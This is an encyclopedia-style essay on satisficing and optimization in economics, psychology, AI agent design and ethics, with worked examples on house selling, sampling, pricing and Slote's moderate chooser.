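In artificial intelligence, a designer can choose the method so that the agent doesn't have to. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in *Do the Right Thing* (1991), studied programs that choose their own computations. A computation is worth running if the expected improvement in the final choice outweighs the time it takes. Calculating this exactly would restart the regress, so they estimated it quickly, for example by considering only one computation at a time.

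In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Devika Subramanian removed the need for the program to make this choice by asking which program would perform best on a given machine in a given type of environment. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected value that program l achieves on machine M in environment E. A bounded-optimal program has the highest V of all the programs that M can run. V needs no separate penalty for deliberation, because a program that thinks for too long acts too late and gets a lower V. The program doesn't have to calculate V or compare itself with other programs. One of their examples is an automated mail sorter, which has limited time to decide where each letter should go.

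The agent no longer faces the regress, but the designer might. Radner had met this difficulty in the theory of teams, in which an organizer designs the decision rules for a firm's members. Even some simple versions of the organizer's problem quickly became intractable, and he concluded that no one was intellectually capable of designing fully rational rules for real firms.

A designer has one advantage over a person making a single decision, because many agents can use the same rule. If it costs $240 to work out a good standard for selling houses and 1,000 sellers use it, each seller's share is 24 cents, so the expense that made the calculation pointless for one seller hardly matters. A bounded-optimal program can also be a benchmark for other programs, even if nobody knows how to find it.

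Whether the best program satisfices depends on the machine and the task. For the house seller who pays $200 for each offer, a very simple program that takes the first offer of at least $18,000 does as well as any other. For other tasks, the best method that needs little computation may not use a standard.

### When one sample is enough

Edward Vul and colleagues studied such a case in *One and Done?* (2014). Other researchers had found that people often seem to base decisions on only one or a few imagined outcomes, which looks like a poor use of what they know. Vul and colleagues asked how many outcomes a person should imagine if each one takes time.

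In a simple version of the problem, a person bets repeatedly on which of two outcomes, A or B, will happen. In each round, A has a probability p, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. She doesn't know p, but when she imagines an outcome, she imagines A with probability p. Each imagined outcome is a sample, and she bets on whichever comes up more often in her samples.

With one sample, she wins with probability p² + (1 − p)², which averages two-thirds over all values of p. With an odd number k of samples, the average is 3/4 − 1/(4(k + 2)). Even if she knew p exactly, she would win only three-quarters of her bets on average. The table assumes that placing a bet takes 20 times as long as drawing a sample.

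| Samples per bet | Share of bets won | Time per bet | Bets won per 1,000 units of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0% | 20 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 21 | 31.7 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 23 | 30.4 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 25 | 28.6 |
| 99 | 74.8% | 119 | 6.3 |

More samples improve each bet but leave time for fewer bets. A single sample gives the most wins here, and it remains the best choice when placing a bet takes between 3 and 39 times as long as drawing a sample. The result depends on having other bets to move on to. Someone with only one bet and plenty of time should take more samples.

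This supports the first part of the choice-of-method reduction, since a crude method beats a careful one once we count the time spent deciding. It doesn't support the second part, because a person who draws one sample and acts on it isn't checking options against a standard, and so isn't satisficing.

### People as good users of limited minds

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned this kind of reasoning into a general method in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). A researcher describes a task, the mental operations available to people, and the time and effort each operation takes. She then works out which strategy has the highest expected payoff after a deduction for that time and effort, and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, she revises her assumptions about the task or the mind and tries again. The method doesn't require people to calculate the best strategy themselves,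 since they might have acquired it through evolution or learning.

Revising the costs and the list of strategies to fit people's behaviour has the same weakness as explaining their stopping rules by unmeasured search costs. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* discusses the principle, sometimes named after Good, that a rational person never turns down free information. The principle's defenders explain apparent exceptions by pointing to a hidden cost of learning, a related habit that is older than resource-rational analysis.

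Experiments that directly vary the penalties for delay and error are more informative. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues ran one on anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to the number they start from. If people adjust their first guess only until further adjustment isn't worth the time, they should stay closer to it when delay is penalized more and move further from it when errors are penalized more. *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (2018) reports both effects. This is good evidence that people take account of the time thinking takes, though they could respond in the right direction without finding the best balance between speed and accuracy.

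Some errors are hard to explain as a way of saving effort. *Can Resources Save Rationality?*, a commentary by Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues on an article by Lieder and Griffiths, uses the size-weight illusion as an example. When people lift two objects of the same weight but different sizes, they expect the larger one to be heavier, but the smaller one feels heavier. If people were only saving effort, we might expect their judgments to stay too close to their initial expectations, but their judgments move in the opposite direction.

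### Who does the optimizing

Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, repeats a "hallway syllogism" that the political scientist Jonathan Bendor formulated in order to criticize it. According to the syllogism, bounded rationality comes down to satisficing, and satisficing is just a theory of search that includes the resources that computation uses, so bounded rationality is only a small change to the theory of optimal search. Accepting this argument means confusing the person who follows a satisficing rule with whoever or whatever selected it, even when the rule is the best one available.

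Suppose an adviser calculates that $18,000 is the best standard for the house seller and tells her to take the first offer that reaches it. The seller is satisficing, though the adviser optimized to set her standard. While the market stays the same, she acts exactly as she would if she had done the calculation herself. But if prices rise so that offers range from $20,000 to $30,000, a seller who notices this and optimizes will raise her standard to $28,000 and be left with an average of $28,000 after paying $200 for each offer. A seller who still follows the adviser's instructions will take the first offer and be left with an average of only $24,800.

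The economist Tjalling Koopmans made a similar point about firms. Some economists justified the assumption that firms maximize profits by arguing that competition drives out those that don't. Koopmans replied that, if this was their reason, they should base their theory on the selection process itself, because it leads to profit maximization only in certain circumstances. Blume and Easley later modelled this process and concluded that he was right to be concerned.

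The optimizer may also have different goals from the agent. If the adviser pays the $200 for each offer himself and earns 5% of the sale price, an extra $1,000 for the house brings him only $50. His income is highest when the standard is about $11,060. If the seller follows that standard, her rule comes from optimization, but it doesn't maximize what she gets.

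## Satisficing where no best option can be identified

An adviser can tell a house seller that $18,000 is her best standard only if he knows how offers are distributed and what each one costs to get. The cost-inclusive and choice-of-method reductions both depend on such an optimum, because they claim that a satisficer's standard or method is the best one. If no best option exists, or nobody can identify one, it is unclear what satisficing would reduce to.

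### How an optimum can be missing

Artinger and colleagues classify decisions by what the chooser can know. Under risk, she knows every option, every possible outcome and every probability. Under ambiguity, she lacks only the probabilities. They reserve "uncertainty" for cases where she can't list the possible outcomes in advance. Savage's example was planning a picnic, to which he thought expected utility theory didn't apply. The table also lists two other obstacles, problems too large to solve and goals with no common scale.

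| Situation | What is missing | Is there a best option? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | Nothing | Yes, and she can calculate it in principle |
| Ambiguity | Probabilities | It depends on how she treats the missing probabilities |
| Intractability | Enough computing power | Yes, but nobody can find it |
| Uncertainty | A full list of outcomes | Nobody can say in advance |
| No common scale | An exchange rate between goals | Perhaps not |

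Artinger and colleagues use the difference between risk and uncertainty to explain why two groups of researchers disagree about satisficing. Those who study it under risk compare it with a known optimum. They find either that satisficing falls short of that optimum or, when searching uses resources, that the optimal rule is itself a form of satisficing. Those who study uncertain or intractable problems have no known optimum, so they compare rules with each other and often find that simple ones do well.

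Intractability is the least serious obstacle to reducing satisficing to optimization. Chess allows roughly 10^120 different games, but every position has at least one best move. A satisficing player might happen to choose one, though nobody can check whether they have. Gigerenzer (1997) points out in *Bounded Rationality: Models of Fast and Frugal Inference* that "incalculable" can mean too hard for any mind or machine, or only too hard for an ordinary person. If a problem is incalculable only in the second sense, a person with a better computer might no longer need to satisfice.

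In his Nobel lecture, Simon said that decision makers can handle such problems by finding either the best solution to a simplified model or a good-enough solution to a more realistic one. He had helped develop a method of the first kind for companies whose sales fluctuate. The best production plan is usually too hard to find, but if every cost follows a quadratic formula, the best rule is simple to compute. Although this rule is optimal for the model, it is at best satisfactory in the actual factory. Simon called both approaches satisficing, though a manager who solves the simplified model isn't searching for the first option that meets a standard.

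### Unbeaten options and best options

Simon came across goals with no common scale in 1934–35, while studying Milwaukee's playgrounds. The school board and the public works department ran them jointly and kept disagreeing about how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. According to his economics textbooks, they should have moved money from one to the other until an extra dollar did equal good in both. Simon concluded that they couldn't do this because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did. The two organizations also disagreed about what a playground was. One saw it as a green space in a grey city, and the other as a place for children to play with adult guidance.

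Suppose they have to choose among three plans:

| Plan | Acres kept in good condition | Hours of supervised play a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 25 |
| C | 10 | 35 |

Plan A is better than C in both acres and hours. But without an exchange rate between the two, neither A nor B is better than the other, and we can't call them equally good either. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen called an option maximal if no available option is better, and optimal if it is at least as good as every other. Plans A and B are both maximal, but no plan is optimal. Sen illustrated the difference with Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Either haystack would be a maximal choice, and starving is worse than both.

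A defender of redescription can reply that managers who choose A must value an hour of supervision at more than 8/15 of an acre, since A offers 15 more hours than B but 8 fewer acres. But the managers might choose B from the same three plans next year without changing their minds about lawns or children, in which case the exchange rate would describe each choice without explaining it.

Satisficing doesn't even guarantee a maximal option. If the managers require 9 acres and 30 hours and look at C first, they will take it, although A is better on both measures.

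The economist Reinhard Selten, at first with Heinz Sauermann, addressed this problem with a theory of aspiration adaptation. The chooser has a standard for each goal and an order for adjusting them. She raises standards step by step while some option still meets them all, and lowers one if no option does. She stops when she can't raise any standard. Suppose the managers start at 9 acres and 25 hours, which all three plans meet. If they raise the standard for hours first, they can reach 40 hours and then 12 acres, which leaves plan A. If they start with acres, they can reach 20 acres, which leaves plan B. With small enough steps, they avoid C and never need an exchange rate. However, which unbeaten plan they choose depends on where they start and which goal they consider more urgent.

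The same situation can arise when probabilities are unknown. An investor who doesn't know how likely a slump is can treat her returns in a boom and in a slump as separate goals. Shares that return 130 in a boom and 80 in a slump are then neither better nor worse than cash that returns 100 in both. Güth (2008), in *Prior-Free Optimality and Satisficing*, finds that without probabilities, optimality usually narrows the options to a set instead of a single choice. The options that guarantee some achievable pair of standards form a much larger set, which always overlaps with the first. A satisficer may therefore choose as well as an optimizer, but she isn't guaranteed to.

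There is some evidence that people use a separate standard for each attribute even in small purchases. Artinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe (2012), who tracked people's eyes as they chose instant noodles. A model with fixed standards predicted the choices much better than one based on expected utility.

But people who use separate standards don't necessarily lack an exchange rate between them. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, imagines a traveller who wants a hotel room for under $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and breakfast. She rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and later books a barely satisfactory one near the top of her price range. Thorstad thinks she would probably change her mind if someone showed her both rooms. If so, she could weigh price against distance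 all along, but her rule made no allowance for this, and she turned down a room she would have preferred. The managers choosing between A and B had no such better option.

### When a rule of thumb beats an estimated optimum

Even when there is a best standard, trying to estimate it can give worse results than using a rule of thumb. Artinger and colleagues explain this by dividing the average squared error of an estimate into three parts:

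error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the estimates are from the truth on average, variance is how much they differ between data samples, and noise is the error that would remain even with perfect knowledge. A rule that ignores most of the data may be biased, but its variance is low.

A biased standard can do better than an unbiased estimate if it varies less. Suppose the house seller who pays $200 for each offer, and whose reservation value is $18,000, estimates that value from a few past sales. She is right on average, but half the time her estimate is $1,000 too high and half the time it is $1,000 too low. After search costs, she averages $17,500 when she uses $19,000 and about $17,830 when she uses $17,000, or about $17,670 overall. A neighbour who always uses $17,500 averages $17,950, even though that standard is $500 too low.

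The neighbour's rule works only because $17,500 happens to suit this market. Gigerenzer and his colleagues call a rule ecologically rational to the extent that it suits the environment in which people use it. (Dekker and Remic (2018), in *Two types of ecological rationality*, note that economists also use the term in a rival sense.)

Some of the best evidence for simple rules comes from prediction. Marketing managers often assume that a customer will buy again if she has bought something within a set number of days. Artinger and colleagues report that, across 60 datasets, this rule predicted future events better than complex machine-learning methods. They also cite a comparison of investment methods in which a standard optimizing method would have needed about 250 years of data to beat dividing money equally among 25 assets.

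These results support simple rules more than they support satisficing. Artinger and colleagues call the marketing rule satisficing because it uses a threshold, but the manager doesn't search through options and stop at one that is good enough. They acknowledge that dividing money equally involves neither a threshold nor a search. They also report that in another comparison, covering 63 datasets, simple rules lost their advantage as the amount of data grew.

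An optimizer could respond by choosing the rule with the best balance of bias and variance. Artinger and colleagues answer that calculating the bias requires knowing the true process behind the data, which the chooser doesn't know. They recommend testing rules against each other on new data. But someone who tests five rules and keeps the most accurate is optimizing over those five. This gives limited support to the choice-of-method reduction, because an optimizer may choose a satisficing rule. The test doesn't show that the chosen rule is the best possible, or that it will still work when conditions change.

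### How dealers price used cars

Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025), in *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, studied satisficing in a real market. For 15 months from December 2010, they tracked two BMW models on Germany's largest used-car website and compared cars that matched on 27 advertised attributes. A dealer's price works like an aspiration level because the dealer sells to the first customer willing to pay it.

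On average, dealers set their starting price 46% of the way from the price of the cheapest matching car to that of the most expensive. Of the 628 dealers, 51% kept the price fixed for regular periods, averaging 24 days, and lowered it after each one until the car sold. Another 27% also lowered their prices in steps but shortened the wait before each cut, from 47 days at first to 37 later. The typical reduction was about 3.4%. Artinger and Gigerenzer say that 97% of dealers used an aspiration-level rule, but this includes the 19% who never changed a price. Those dealers weren't adapting their standard, though they may have been satisficing with a fixed one.

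This way of setting prices produces what Artinger and Gigerenzer call the "cheap twin paradox". Suppose a dealer lists a car at €25,000 and lowers the price to €24,150 after 24 days. If an identical car arrives on day 30 and also starts at €25,000, the two are priced €850 apart. For 14% of the cars, the same dealer was offering a matching car at a different price on the same day. Some of these twins may have differed in ways the advertisements didn't mention, or in mileage, which was rounded to the nearest 10,000 kilometres for matching. But the pattern is hard to explain if dealers used all their information, because a car's failure to sell at €25,000 is also evidence about what its twin will sell for.

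Economists usually explain differences in price with equilibrium models, in which no seller can gain by changing strategy alone. In a 1980 model by Hal Varian, some customers buy the cheapest car on the market and others don't compare prices. Competitors could undercut any predictable price, so sellers choose their prices at random within a range. The model correctly predicts that both the average price and the spread of prices rise with the number of matching cars. Two rival equilibrium models got at least one of these predictions wrong.

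Varian's model doesn't describe what individual dealers did. Dealers choosing prices at random would have raised them about as often as they lowered them, but 97% of price changes were reductions. The model also doesn't predict high starting prices, long waits between changes or cheap twins. A market can therefore look as if optimizers produced it even when the sellers follow a much simpler rule.

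Artinger and Gigerenzer estimate that dealers made an average profit of 18% per car and would have made 7% with the random strategy. This comparison probably favours the dealers, because the estimate for the random strategy allows for customers who go to other sellers, while the estimate for the dealers treats every car that left the website as sold at its last listed price. Artinger and Gigerenzer didn't compare the dealers with an optimizer who adjusts prices while learning about demand, and they leave that to future research.

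The evidence that dealers adapted their rule to local conditions is also modest. For each additional competitor in the region, they waited about 3% less before changing a price, which makes sense if seeing more competitors' prices helps them judge the market sooner. But local conditions explained only about 3% of the variation in waiting times, and the number of competitors had no clear effect on starting prices or the size of reductions.

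### Robust satisficing

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim proposed a different approach for people who have estimates but don't know how wrong those estimates might be. They set a standard for the outcome and choose the option that would still meet it under the largest error in their estimates. Ben-Haim, the psychologist Barry Schwartz and Cliff Dacso defended this as a norm of rational choice, under the name "robust satisficing", in *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2011).

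Suppose an investor estimates that fund A will return 10% and fund B 7%, but her estimate for A could be off by four times as much. If h measures how wrong the estimates could be, the worst returns, in percent, are 10 − 8h for A and 7 − 2h for B. If she needs 4%, A is safe up to h = 0.75 and B up to h = 1.5, so she chooses B. If she needs 8%, B falls short even if its estimate is exactly right, so she chooses A. Someone who maximized the estimated return would choose A in both cases.

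The investor isn't satisficing in Simon's sense, because she compares the funds and takes the one with the highest h. Schwartz and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing robustness, so she is still optimizing, though she no longer claims to get the highest return. Under some assumptions, she also chooses as if she were maximizing her probability of reaching the standard. For example, if the errors in both estimates follow the same bell curve, stretched four times wider for A, the more robust fund is also the one more likely to reach the standard.

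Robustness also depends on what she assumes about the errors. If she judged A's estimate to be as reliable as B's, A would be more robust at every standard. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has argued that the method is a form of the old max-min rule, applied to errors around an estimate that may itself be poor. The investor could avoid maximizing by taking the first fund she finds that is safe up to h = 1, but she would still have to assume something about the errors.

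### Whether adapting standards lead to the optimum

Simon conceded that adapting one's aspirations might match optimal choice in the long run. A developer who sells hundreds of similar houses could come close this way. She faces the same costs and offers as the house seller but doesn't know how the offers are distributed. On many houses, she accepts the first offer of at least $16,000. She then calculates her average proceeds after search costs and uses that amount as her next standard. The first standard leaves her with an average of $17,500, the second with $17,950, and the third with about $17,999, so she approaches the reservation value of $18,000 without estimating any probabilities.

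This works because the reservation value equals the average amount an optimal searcher is left with after search costs. If a standard leaves the developer with an average amount equal to the standard, it must be the reservation value. If she ignores search costs and resets her standard to the average sale price, it rises from $16,000 to $18,000, $19,000, $19,500 and on toward $20,000. At $19,500 she needs an average of 20 offers per sale and is left with only $15,750. Like other learning from practice, this method takes many sales in a stable market.

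Adaptation is less reliable when people have to try an option to learn how good it is. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Case Based Optimization*, treat the aspiration level as a judgement of what one can reasonably hope for, so it should respond to experience. Suppose a shopkeeper can earn $50 a week with one supplier or $80 with another. Each week she moves her aspiration level halfway towards what she just earned, and she switches supplier if she earned less than the old level. If she starts with the worse supplier and a level of $100, she lowers it to $75, switches, earns $80 and stays. If she starts with the same supplier but a level of $40, she is satisfied with $50 and never discovers that she could earn $80.

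Luck can also prevent her from settling on the better option. Suppose one supplier delivers on time 90% of the time and the other 60%, and she switches after every late delivery. She stays with the better supplier for an average of 10 deliveries at a time and with the worse one for 2.5, so she uses the better one 80% of the time. As a result, 84% of her deliveries arrive on time, compared with 75% if she chose at random and 90% if she always used the better supplier. If the better supplier were never late, she would eventually find it and stay.

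In *Satisficing: A 'Pretty Good' Heuristic*, Bendor, Kumar and Siegel (2009) reach a similar conclusion with a general mathematical model. Satisficing can lead to optimal behaviour in the long run in one class of problems, but in all others it leads to sensible, suboptimal behaviour. In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) study repeated choices among options with unknown rewards and show that several satisficing aims are equivalent to standard maximizing ones. Depending on which of these aims she has, the chooser either keeps exploring forever or explores only a limited number of times.

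Competition can push satisficers towards the optimum when their own experience doesn't. Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, modelled firms that look for a new routine only when their current one isn't performing well enough. He proved that, under certain assumptions, selection among such firms can lead to the same equilibrium as profit maximization. Suppose every firm makes a product for $10, sells it for $10 and is content to break even. No firm looks for a better method, even if one would cut the cost to $8. If one firm finds that method anyway and expands, the price falls, and the others must look for a better method or close. Reaching the optimum therefore depends on some firms continuing to experiment.

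Artinger and colleagues describe a 1986 study by Witt in which selection didn't generally favour firms that maximized expected profit. These firms competed over many periods with firms that satisficed when setting prices and firms that repeated whatever had worked before. Which kind survived depended strongly on the starting conditions.

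## Choosing less than the best when the best costs nothing more

In all the cases so far, the chooser has faced some obstacle to getting the best option, such as the price of another offer or ignorance of the market. The philosopher Michael Slote asked whether a person who knows of a better option, and could have it at no extra cost, can still reasonably take one that is good enough. If she can, the costs of searching and deliberating don't explain all satisficing.

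### Slote's moderate people

One example in Slote's *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985) is about turning down a free snack. It is mid-afternoon, and you are neither hungry nor full. A refrigerator next to your desk holds free candy bars and soft drinks, and you know you would enjoy one. You aren't dieting, busy or worried about spoiling your dinner, but you don't take anything, because you are fine as you are. Slote thinks most people sometimes do this and that it isn't irrational.

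A snack is such a small good that going without it might not seem like a loss. Slote therefore adds the example of a fairy-tale hero who can wish for anything and asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life. The hero can admit that he would be better off with more, but he sticks to his request if the wish-granter asks whether he is sure.

The idea of choosing less than the best when the best costs nothing more goes further than Simon did. In 1959 Simon wrote that a firm with several options at or above its aspiration level will choose the best of those it knows about. Such a firm may still miss a better option because it stopped looking.

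In another version of Slote's house-seller example, the seller's agent receives a firm offer that the seller considers good enough. The buyer thinks the seller is out of town and is happy to wait a few days for an answer. The seller could use those days to see whether a higher offer comes in, without risking the first, but he accepts immediately. Yet Slote says in a footnote that if firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 were both available, nothing need stop the same seller from taking the $90,000. Taking a higher offer that is already available does not involve the "grubbing" that holding out for one can.

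These two choices don't fit together if the seller cares only about the price. Suppose that if he waits, he has a one-in-four chance of getting $90,000 and otherwise gets the $80,000 already on offer. If he prefers $90,000 to $80,000, no utility function over prices can make it better to accept immediately. He must care about something else, and the word "grubbing" suggests that he objects to holding out for more. If he is risk-neutral, that objection must outweigh an expected gain of $2,500. Slote denies that the seller finds the transaction unpleasant, so he may object to being a person who haggles. But that is still a reason against waiting, so waiting has a downside for him.

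### The dilemma

Slote had defended similar ideas at a symposium in 1984, where the philosopher Philip Pettit replied to him. Pettit accepted that the moderate person has a reason for her choice, since it is good enough, but argued that this gives her no reason to prefer it to a better option, which is good enough too. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, imagines a seller who gets offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time and prefers the larger. Because both offers are satisfactory, she can't justify taking the smaller one by saying that it is satisfactory.

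The seller might have some other reason to take less, such as liking the family who offered $200,000. But then pleasing the family is one of the things she wants from the sale, and an optimizer who wanted the same things could make the same choice. This puts Slote in a dilemma. If the satisficer has a reason to take less, a critic can add it to her objective and call her a maximizer, and if she has no reason, her choice looks arbitrary.

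*We Are Optimizers* describes a house sale in which five committed buyers make offers with no delay between them, each 20% higher than the one before. The seller, Moe, knows all the offers in advance and cares only about the price. If the lowest offer is $200,000, the highest is about $415,000. Nothing in the example could explain why Moe would take the lowest. We can explain his choice by supposing that he places enough special value on a modest sale, but then the lowest offer is the optimal one.

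### Choosing without a reason

Slote's first reply is that a rational choice doesn't always require a reason to prefer one option to another. Buridan's ass, for example, should just pick one of its two equally good haystacks. But a seller offered $200,000 and $210,000 has a better option. Schmidtz proposes that a choice is rational only if the chooser didn't recognize clearly better reasons for an option she gave up. This allows the ass to pick either haystack, but it doesn't allow the seller to take the smaller offer.

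Schmidtz explains ordinary satisficing by distinguishing a local optimum, the best result in one part of life, from a global optimum, the best result for life as a whole. A person may take the first satisfactory house to leave more time for her work and family. A commuter late for her train may grab any blouse because choosing carefully isn't worth the delay. In both cases, satisficing locally helps the person do well overall. Schmidtz thinks satisficing can be rational only as a means of this kind, because giving up the chance of a better result requires a strategic reason.

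Slote describes a woman who wants to be a fine lawyer like her mother, but not the best lawyer she could possibly be. He thinks this limit on her ambition need not serve any further purpose. Schmidtz suggests purposes it might serve, such as leaving her time for her children or giving her a more concrete goal. He also points out that a satisficer need not be moderate, since someone's standard for a satisfactory life might be to become a millionaire by the age of thirty.

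Schmidtz doubts that our intuitions about the seller who accepts immediately support Slote. In real housing markets, turning down a good offer is risky. Slote can stipulate that there is no risk, but our sense that the seller is being reasonable may still come from real markets, where there is some. This is a good reason to be cautious about imaginary cases, though it applies less to the snack example, which is familiar and involves no obvious risk.

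Schmidtz's own position has a weakness. He says no goal can compete with the global optimum, because that optimum includes all of a person's goals. If everything she cares about counts towards how well her life goes, any choice she makes for a reason can count as an attempt to optimize globally, and the claim is close to being another redescription. If only some things count, such as her health and enjoyment, she can also care about other things, and the fairy-tale hero may do so.

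Schmidtz accepts that a global optimum doesn't always exist. He borrows an example from John Pollock, in which an immortal man owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that waiting another day is always worthwhile. If the man always chooses the better option, he never drinks it. He should pick some day, such as New Year's Eve, even though the next day would be better. Settling for less than he could get is rational here because no day is best. The seller with two offers can't use this defence, since $210,000 is the best she can get.

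### Reasons to take less

Slote's second reply is that the moderate person does have a reason to take less, namely that the better option is far more than she needs. As an example, he imagines someone giving away copies of the morning paper. Many people would take one copy rather than two, even if the second was no trouble to carry and nobody else wanted it. Slote thinks being satisfied with one's present situation is also a reason. If an overeager hotel employee offers to exchange a guest's newspaper for an identical copy, the guest may refuse because she is happy with the one she has.

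Nobody loses anything by refusing a newspaper in these examples, so a critic could say that such reasons only break ties. Slote compares this with the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick's use of equality only to choose between actions that produced the same total happiness. Slote finds Sidgwick's view unstable, because if equality matters in itself, it should sometimes outweigh some happiness. But a reason that only breaks ties is coherent. A driver may choose between two equally safe cars by colour without accepting any extra danger for a nicer colour. The newspaper examples therefore don't show that lack of need can outweigh a real benefit.

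A critic can say that a hero who chooses modest wealth over great wealth is still optimizing, because his objective includes a preference for modest wealth. Slote replies that this confuses what people want most with what is good for them. A person who gives up his life for others may be acting on his strongest preference, but we don't conclude that he was seeking his own greatest good. In the same way, the hero may prefer modest wealth even though great wealth would be better for him. This is a good reply to the claim that people always maximize their own well-being, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that some utility function fits the hero's choice.

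Slote comes close to accepting that the hero optimizes in a wider sense. The philosopher Donald Davidson described weakness of will as, roughly, doing one thing while believing that another available action would be better. Slote distinguishes actions from their results, so the hero need not fit this description, even though he seems to. Great wealth would be a better result for him, but he needn't think that asking for it would be a better action. He can believe he did the best thing he could, and an optimizer could say the same.

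### Whether reasons must add up to a requirement

The dilemma assumes that all of a person's reasons can go on one scale and that rationality requires the option with the highest total. Michael Byron describes this way of thinking in his introduction to the essay collection *Satisficing and Maximizing*, using the example of a man who has a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz and prefers the Zinfandel. If his preference already takes account of all his reasons, the fact that the Shiraz is satisfactory can't give him a further reason to choose it. In an earlier article, *Satisficing and optimality* (1998), Byron argued that satisficing is inconsistent with instrumentalist theories as commonly understood, which treat rationality as finding means to one's ends.

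One can resist the dilemma by denying that there is a single scale. If the hero can't weigh a simple life against wealth, just as the Milwaukee managers couldn't weigh lawns against supervised play, he can have a reason for his modest wish without maximizing anything. But then the larger fortune isn't better overall, so he isn't turning down a better option.

Another way is to deny that rationality requires the option with the most reasons in its favour. Byron suggests that it might instead impose duties, as morality does. Many people think that we must call an ambulance for an injured stranger but needn't risk our lives to save one. Similarly, a person's reasons might favour the Zinfandel without requiring him to choose it. If so, he needs no special reason to drink the Shiraz, and the dilemma fails. But someone who holds this view has to explain why rationality requires only what is good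 enough. Danger explains why we needn't do more for the stranger, but choosing the Zinfandel isn't dangerous and costs nothing extra.

### Good enough in morality

The same problem arises in ethics. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, and most say we should bring about the best results we can. Slote proposed that an action is right if its results are good enough. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (Hurka 2004) distinguishes two standards for "good enough". The absolute standard is a fixed level of goodness, and the comparative standard is a reasonable share of the largest improvement the agent could make.

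In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) objects that every version of the view he formulates allows people to prevent a better outcome. Suppose saving eight of ten patients is good enough, and a machine will save all ten if a nurse leaves it alone. She could switch it off early, for no reason, and let two patients die. Under a simple satisficing rule, she has done nothing wrong, because eight patients survive.

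The replies to Bradley consider what the best action would demand of the agent. *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (Rogers 2010) develops a rule that, roughly, requires an appreciably better result unless achieving it involves a significant sacrifice. Under this rule, the nurse must leave the machine on, but a man relaxing on a bench needn't walk to a snack stand for a candy bar, because the pleasure is too small relative to the effort. Rogers admits that we judge which sacrifices are significant largely by intuition.

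*Willpower Satisficing* (Chappell 2019) sets a limit on how much willpower morality can demand. An action is permissible if the agent could not have produced a better result with that much willpower or with as much as the action itself takes, whichever is greater. Suppose the limit is 10 units. A small donation takes 10 units and saves three lives. A large donation takes 20 and saves eight lives if it goes to the best charity, or five if it goes to another. The small donation is permissible, and so is the large one to the best charity. The large donation to the other charity is not, even though it saves more lives than the small one, because the donor could have saved eight with the same willpower.

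Chappell measures willpower rather than money because the same financial loss can be easier or harder to accept. For example, a person who sets up a donation while sleepwalking may find it easier to let the payment go through than to make the same one deliberately. A limit on willpower could excuse vicious people who find it very hard to care about others, so Chappell raises the limit for people whose moral concern is inadequate.

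Neither reply helps Slote defend turning down an improvement that demands nothing extra, because both allow someone to do less than the best only when doing better would demand more of her. Chappell also thinks that people have most reason to maximize, and uses satisficing only to say what is permissible.

### A basic attitude or a means

In a later essay, Slote distinguished between satisficing as a means to a better result overall and satisficing that is rational without being a means to anything. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, argues that the second kind must also differ from taking less for a competing reason. Someone who gives up a benefit to respect another person's rights may still want as much of that benefit as she can get. Tucker uses "satisficing" only for a person who aims at a certain amount of something purely for its own sake, doesn't aim at as much as she can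 get, and knowingly takes less than the best because it meets this aim. He thinks Slote's examples could involve either satisficing in this sense or a competing reason. He also thinks the main objections to it fail, so he regards the question as open.

One way to test whether someone satisfices as a basic attitude is to remove whatever deterred them from the better option. A buyer who took the first satisfactory house to save time would switch if a friend found her a better one at the same price before she had committed herself. Slote's seller, who objects to holding out, can take $90,000 once someone firmly offers it, so neither of them is a satisficer in this sense.

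The fairy-tale hero is a more promising example, because he refuses great wealth he could have just by asking. But he may dislike excess. To find out, the wish-granter could give him the large fortune first and let him exchange it for a modest one. If he exchanges it, he prefers modest wealth to great wealth, because he already had enough. An optimizer could have the same preference.

If the hero wants only to have enough, he has no reason to exchange the large fortune, and he had no reason to ask for it either. Both fortunes meet his aim equally well, so he can pick one without a reason, as Buridan's ass can pick one of two identical haystacks. This would answer Pettit's objection, but only if the hero has no reason to choose great wealth even though it would be better for him. Slote doesn't claim this, since he says that a moderate person prefers what is better for her when other things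 are equal.

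## Human maximizers and satisficers as measured by questionnaires

The psychologists Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002) proposed in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* that some people, called maximizers, generally look for the best option, while others, called satisficers, look for one that is good enough. Simon had used satisficing to describe how anyone with limited knowledge and computing power chooses, whereas Schwartz and colleagues treated it as one end of a scale along which people vary.

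They expected the difference to matter most when there are many options. A satisficer who has found something acceptable can ignore further options. A maximizer can't be sure she has the best until she has examined them all, so every new option is one more thing to check and possibly regret. Their satisficer still prefers more to less. She doesn't go looking for something better, but she takes it if she happens to come across it. So she isn't a satisficer in Tucker's sense, which requires that she not aim at as much as she can get.

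### The Maximization Scale

To tell maximizers from satisficers, Schwartz and colleagues wrote 13 statements, which people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Six are mostly about looking for alternatives, such as checking other radio stations while listening to a decent one. Four are about finding choices hard, such as struggling to pick a video to rent. The other three are mainly about standards, including "I never settle for second best." A person's score is their average rating. A separate scale of five statements measures regret.

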